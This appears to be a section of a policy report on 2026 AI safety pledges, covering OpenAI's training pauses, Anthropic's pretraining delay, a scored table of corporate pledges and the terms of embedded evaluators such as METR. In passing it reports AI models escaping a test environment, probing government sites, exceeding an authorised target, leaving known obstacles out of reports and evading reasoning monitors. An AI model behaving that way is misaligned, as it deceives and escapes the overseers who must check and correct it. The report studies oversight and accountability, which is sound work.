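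OpenAI slowed some of its training before Amodei's essay or the accord. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘 [Liu], 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Some of this work had resumed by the time of the report, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold while it studied smaller runs.

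The pause came at a commercially awkward time for OpenAI. Liu reports that the company's revenue had grown by 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had good reason to keep training, so the pause is some evidence that it was willing to put safety ahead of its commercial interests. But Liu also describes sceptics who suspected that "safety" might become an AI company's standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company paused for safety or to hide a bad run.

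In September OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, because agents had probed government sites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

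OpenAI shelved a finished flagship model without waiting for its rivals, which was more expensive than signing a letter. The cost was limited, however, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in early September, and about seven weeks later it had a replacement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as a "frontier model for your hardest projects".

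Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes and discusses OpenAI's safety report on the replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework. Most of its alignment results were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but doubts that the extra safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

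These findings do not show that OpenAI lowered its standards to release GPT-6.2 Astra. The company says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have had worse faults. But OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

### Anthropic's delay

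Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, so it took no product off the market. According to the passage from Amodei's essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed the work "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI's pauses followed serious failures.

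A six-week delay may be a substantial sacrifice. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would put nearly half of it at risk. And if its development really is twice as fast as a year ago, it could make about as much progress in six weeks now as it did in twelve weeks then. But Anthropic can still refine models it has already pretrained during the delay.

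One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might simply be a natural break between two stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. An embedded evaluator could answer the question more directly by checking whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and what it used its computers for instead.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait addresses Amodei's worry about a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. If Anthropic trained such a model every ten weeks, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 20 percent, and by less in practice,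 since researchers could keep using the previous model. An evaluator could easily check compliance against the company's records, but Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier.

### The race continued

The companies kept releasing models throughout these months.

| 2026 | Restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Meta's Muse Glimmer |
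| September | OpenAI pauses again and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 |
| October | | Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2; OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

A company can release new models and still keep a promise to slow down, since Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, not as halting progress. New models can also be safer than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which an older model without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and the new one never did. But if every release is compatible with pacing, it is unclear what would break the promise.

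Prices suggest that competition was as strong as ever. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's new flagship models each cost 20 percent less than the ones they replaced. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens.

The order of events also makes it hard to credit the joint promises for whatever restraint the companies showed. OpenAI paused in August, before Amodei's essay, and announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra before the accord. Anthropic's delay came afterwards, but Amodei presents it as the company's own decision rather than part of an agreement. The public discussion may still have helped by making each company less afraid that rivals would exploit a short delay.

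### Objections from both sides

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint limit on progress could protect whichever company was ahead when it began, and large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than start-ups. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Preserving that advantage makes an agreement possible, but would also make it attractive to a cartel.

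The details of Amodei's proposal weaken the accusation of regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want one mild federal law that replaced stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei instead wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance with the new law to protect a company from liability. Anthropic has also accepted some burdens before any law requires it to. None of this rules out self-interest, but lawmakers can deal with it by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers and not letting the companies choose the limits.

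Mowshowitz himself objects that Anthropic is doing too little. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz answers that a leading company also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the danger. If he is right, AI development would still be unsafe even if every company kept its 2026 promises.

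Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its first decade, the accord is open to the objection that companies are bad at policing themselves. The outside auditors partly answer this objection, but only if someone other than the company learns what they find.

A real agreement to slow down would also need something to measure. Computing power is a better measure than release dates, because a company can keep a powerful model to itself and use it to build the next one. Two companies could each promise to use no more than, say, 40 percent of their computing power to make models more capable, and let inspectors check the figures they report against their data centre records. Without that check, the promise would be as hard to assess as OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent for safety research.

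### What has yet to be tested

The accord has not yet been tested. It will come under strain when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model shortly before launch and a rival is about to release something better. Until then, a company can set up a committee and hire an auditor without giving up much.

Anthropic has started to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, but there is no public sign that they have reported anything the company badly wanted to keep private. The 14-day wait is also untested, and Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise because the company calls it an experiment.

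OpenAI's pauses and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company will sometimes hold back even when that is expensive, but they were not part of a joint pledge. No one can test the endorsements of a slower pace until someone attaches a number to them.

In January 2027, Anthropic will face a harder decision about its delay. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will have to choose between falling further behind and starting to train a model it does not yet consider safe enough.

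## A worked assessment: scoring pledges by their structure

Outsiders can't know what Anthropic will decide in January, but they can compare the structure of a pledge with that of earlier pledges that held or failed. The checks in the previous sections can be summarized as six yes-or-no questions. Before answering them, an assessor copies out the exact words of the pledge and names the shock most likely to make it hard to keep. The answers are then based on the terms in force before that shock arrives.

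| Feature | Answer "yes" if |
|---|---|
| No escape for competition | Nothing in the wording releases the company because of what rivals do. Loose phrases that could cover rivals, such as "when applicable", count as an escape. |
| No single party can amend | The company needs the consent of someone it does not control before it can change the terms. |
| Cheap exit | People who rely on the pledge could move to a comparable substitute within about a year, without redoing their own work. |
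| Still serves the business | Keeping the pledge after the shock does not put the company's main source of money at risk. |
| Outsiders can verify | Someone outside could show, without the company's help, that its conduct no longer matches its words. |
| Outsiders can enforce | Someone outside has the legal power to block or punish a breach. |

Amendment and enforcement are easy to confuse. An attorney general who can sue over the sale of a charity has the power to enforce, but the charity's directors can still agree to the sale without asking him. The business rule is deliberately crude. Almost any company under strain could earn something extra by breaking its pledge, so the rule covers only the company's main source of money, which outsiders can usually identify.

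### Fifteen pledges scored

The scores below are this report's own judgements, and no second person has checked them. The table covers fourteen pledges that came under commercial pressure, plus the licence of the Linux kernel. It leaves out untested pledges, and it omits the overdue Seoul frameworks because no particular shock explains their delay.

| Pledge | No escape for competition | No single party can amend | Cheap exit | Still serves the business | Outsiders can verify | Outsiders can enforce | Total | Outcome |
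|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel's licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 | Kept under strain |
| .org registry stays nonprofit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Kept under strain |
| NATS stays open at CNCF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | Kept under strain |
| Anthropic's military-use limits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 3 | Kept under strain |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Kept under strain |
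| Elastic's "never" | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 | Broken |
| HashiCorp's licence promise | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 | Broken |
| Redis's "always" | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 | Broken |
| OpenAI's limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 | Amended with notice |
| Meta's open models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 | Amended with notice |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2 | Broken |
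| Google's ban on AI weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | 2 | Amended with notice |
| OpenAI's 20 percent for safety | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | 1 | Lapsed unfulfilled |
| OpenAI's openness | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | Amended with notice |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | No | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | Amended with notice |

Some of these answers are debatable. The Internet Society wanted to sell the .org registry, but it could also keep funding itself from the registry's fees, so under the rule its pledge still counts as serving its business. Meta's and OpenAI's openness pledges get a "no" for verification because neither company had said which models it would publish. All three military pledges also get a "no" because outsiders cannot see how an army uses a model on classified networks.

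None of the safety pledges scores a "yes" for exit, because the people a dangerous model might harm cannot move to a substitute.

### Which features go with survival

Only "kept under strain" counts as survival here, so 5 of the 15 pledges survived.

The next table compares how often pledges survived with and without each feature. For example, four pledges needed an outsider's consent to amend, and all four survived. One of the other eleven survived (9 percent), so the gap is 91 percentage points.

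| Feature | Survived with it | Survived without it | Gap in points | Gap after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single party can amend | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 91 | 83 |
| Outsiders can enforce | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 70 | 65 |
| Outsiders can verify | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 45 | 38 |
| Still serves the business | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 40 | 30 |
| No escape for competition | 5 of 13 (38%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 38 | 33 |
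| Cheap exit | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 0 | −13 |

The last column recodes two doubtful cases, the Linux kernel and Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Cloud companies have long sold services built on the kernel, which is the practice the database companies found intolerable, but no single company owns the kernel or bears the loss. Its licence may therefore never have faced a real shock, so the recoding drops it as untested. The Pentagon contract satisfies the amendment rule because neither side could change it alone. But the Pentagon was the party demanding the change, so its consent protected nobody, and the recoding changes the answer for that rule to "no".

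After both changes, the top three features keep their places and the next two swap. A third doubtful case, OpenAI's nonprofit, matters more. It kept its legal control but shares most of its directors with the company. If that counts as a failure, enforcement drops to 50 points in the original table, level with business interest. Shared amendment's first place is more secure than any of the rankings below it.

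The result for exit is surprising, but it fits the software histories, in which the users most likely to leave were often the rivals the company wanted to lose. An easy exit is still worth having because it protects users after a pledge fails, even if it does little to prevent the failure.

Enforcement depends on whether the enforcer objects. The two attorneys general who insisted that OpenAI's nonprofit keep control let the company remove its limit on investors' returns. The sale of edX, which is not in the table, also went ahead although an attorney general could have challenged it. Adding edX to the table would lower the survival rate of enforceable pledges from 4 in 5 to 4 in 6.

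### What the table cannot show

Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and the fifteen pledges show only 11 of them. Ragin (1987), in *The Comparative Method*, developed a way of comparing cases by their combinations of features, and warned that real cases rarely cover all the combinations a researcher needs. For instance, no pledge in the table combines an outside veto over amendments with a clause releasing the company if its rivals are careless, so the table cannot show whether the veto would still help when a pledge has such a clause.

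The result could also be luck. If the amendment rule made no difference, the four pledges that have it would be a random draw from the fifteen. Only 5 of the 1,365 possible draws consist entirely of survivors, a chance of about 1 in 270. After the recoding, though, only two of fourteen pledges have the rule, and the chance that both are survivors is 6 in 91, or about 1 in 15. Anyone who tries six features has a fair chance of finding at least one result that good by accident.

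The cases aren't independent either. Five of the fifteen pledges are OpenAI's, and the database companies watched one another's licence changes before making their own.

Famous failures probably distort the figures more than luck does, because journalists have little reason to write about a company that quietly keeps its licence open for fifteen years. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies had concluded that repressing trade unions helped poor countries grow. Geddes looked at a much wider set of developing countries and found that the relationship largely disappeared.

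The same could happen here. Suppose twenty more software companies could have changed their licences alone and faced a strong cloud rival, but left the licences as they were. The survival rate for pledges that a company can change alone would then rise from 1 in 11 to 21 in 31, or 68 percent, and the gap would shrink from 91 points to 32. A fairer test would list every company that made a certain kind of promise in a certain year, then follow them all.

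Features also occur together. Three of the four pledges that needed outside consent to amend were also enforceable and easy to verify, so the table cannot show which of these features protected them. Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and Big Conclusions*, illustrates how such comparisons can mislead. Two drivers are drunk, but only one meets a car coming from the right, and he crashes. A simple comparison would attribute the crash to the other car and rule out alcohol, because both drivers had been drinking. Similarly, nearly all the pledges in the table lack an escape clause for competition, so the table shows little about how much such a clause matters.

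Comparing dates within one company does not solve this. NineTwoThree, a company blog, reports that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its pause commitment in 2023 and $380 billion when it dropped the commitment in February 2026. The blog's author declines to say that one change caused the other, which is right, because Anthropic's models, its rivals and the law had also changed.

Knowing the outcomes may have influenced the scores, since a scorer who knows that a pledge failed may look harder for weaknesses in it. A second scorer might also read the rules differently. If that person disagreed with one answer in five, 18 of the 90 answers would change. Better evidence could come from several people scoring the old pledges without knowing the outcomes, though it would be hard to find anyone interested in AI who had not heard how OpenAI's turned out.

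Finally, a pledge that requires almost nothing can survive any shock, as with Anthropic's pledge to "strongly consider" a pause. A company could also score well by making a trivial pledge that is hard to escape. The total measures how hard a pledge is to escape, so readers have to judge separately whether the promised conduct would make any difference.

The table is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. All three pledges that scored five or six survived and all seven that scored below three failed, but of the five that scored three, two survived and three failed.

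### A live pledge: Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's September 2026 promise to admit embedded evaluators is still in its first months. Amodei offered them "ongoing, employee-like access". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) uses the stronger word "permanent". "Ongoing" sets no minimum term, so people who remember the promise as permanent may expect more than Anthropic committed to.

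| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No escape for competition | Yes | Anthropic committed itself whatever its rivals did |
| No single party can amend | No | Anthropic can change or end the arrangement |
| Cheap exit | No | The public cannot escape the risks of an unsafe model |
| Still serves the business | Yes | Admitting evaluators does not threaten Anthropic's main sales |
| Outsiders can verify | Yes, narrowly | The evaluators can tell the public whether they have access |
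| Outsiders can enforce | No | No outsider has a clear legal power to make Anthropic keep them |

The total is three, the same as Elastic's "never", and the pledge lacks the two features most closely associated with survival.

The "yes" for verification is the least certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR works in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

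These terms are better than the ones METR had before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic redact any part of it or block it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

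Deeper access soon led to heavier redaction. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so.

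A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the redacted material, even to the committee. She said, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Outsiders can therefore check that METR has access, but they have to take much of what it found on trust. If the pledge covers METR's findings as well as its access, verification becomes a "no" and the total falls to two.

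In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the evaluator METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the strongest, because hiring more people or tightening conflict-of-interest rules would not remove it. METR's funding is less of a concern. METR says it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

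Anthropic pays its other large evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Having that much money at stake in the partnership gives Accenture a reason to avoid a public dispute with Anthropic.

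#### The shock that would test it

So far the pledge has taken up some of Anthropic's office space and staff time and drawn some awkward questions from politicians. A real test would come if METR concluded, days before a major launch, that a model was more dangerous than Anthropic's own report suggested, while a rival was already selling something better. Anthropic is now a listed company, so such a finding could move its share price within minutes and give shareholders or customers material for a lawsuit. Its executives would have a strong reason to call the evidence confidential or to ask for more time before METR published.

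The decision about Anthropic's training delay in January could be a milder version of this test if the evaluators think the company needs more time than its managers think it does.

#### What to watch for

The earliest warning would probably appear in METR's redaction statements. Anthropic has already removed supporting evidence. It would be much worse if METR reported that it could not state a main conclusion, or stopped explaining what it had left out. Publication dates also matter, because a critical report published three weeks after a launch cannot affect the decision to launch.

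Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Outsiders can track access by asking whether METR can see the next training run while it is under way, and resources by asking whether its team of six grows with the number of models. To judge influence, they would need an example of Anthropic changing a decision because of an evaluator's findings.

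OpenAI's version has weaker terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Anthropic would be moving toward similarly weak terms if it replaced its open-ended arrangement with short projects, or began approving what METR could repeat from conversations with staff.

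EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Anthropic could miss that deadline without breaking the pledge itself, but the proposal should show how much control the company is prepared to give up.

#### Terms that would raise the score

The most valuable change would be a fixed-term contract with METR, say for three years, that Anthropic could end early only if an independent arbitrator agreed. Anthropic could no longer withdraw access alone, and METR could go to court if the company shut it out. The pledge would gain both of the legal features it lacks, raising its total score from three to five. The contract would also have to bar the two parties from ending it early by mutual agreement. Otherwise Anthropic could persuade METR to release it, just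 as the seller in Schelling's example could pay to have the buyer released from his bet.

An easier step would be to write the promise into the safety framework that Anthropic publishes under California law. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company failed to keep it. That would add a point for enforcement but none for amendment, because Anthropic could still rewrite the framework as long as it published the change and the reasons for it.

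Neither change would deal with the redactions. To do that, the arbitrator would also need the power to decide what counts as confidential, and METR would need permission to show its full evidence to a regulator or a parliamentary committee bound to secrecy. Anthropic has good reasons to keep its training methods from competitors, but those reasons are much weaker when applied to a public body that builds no models.
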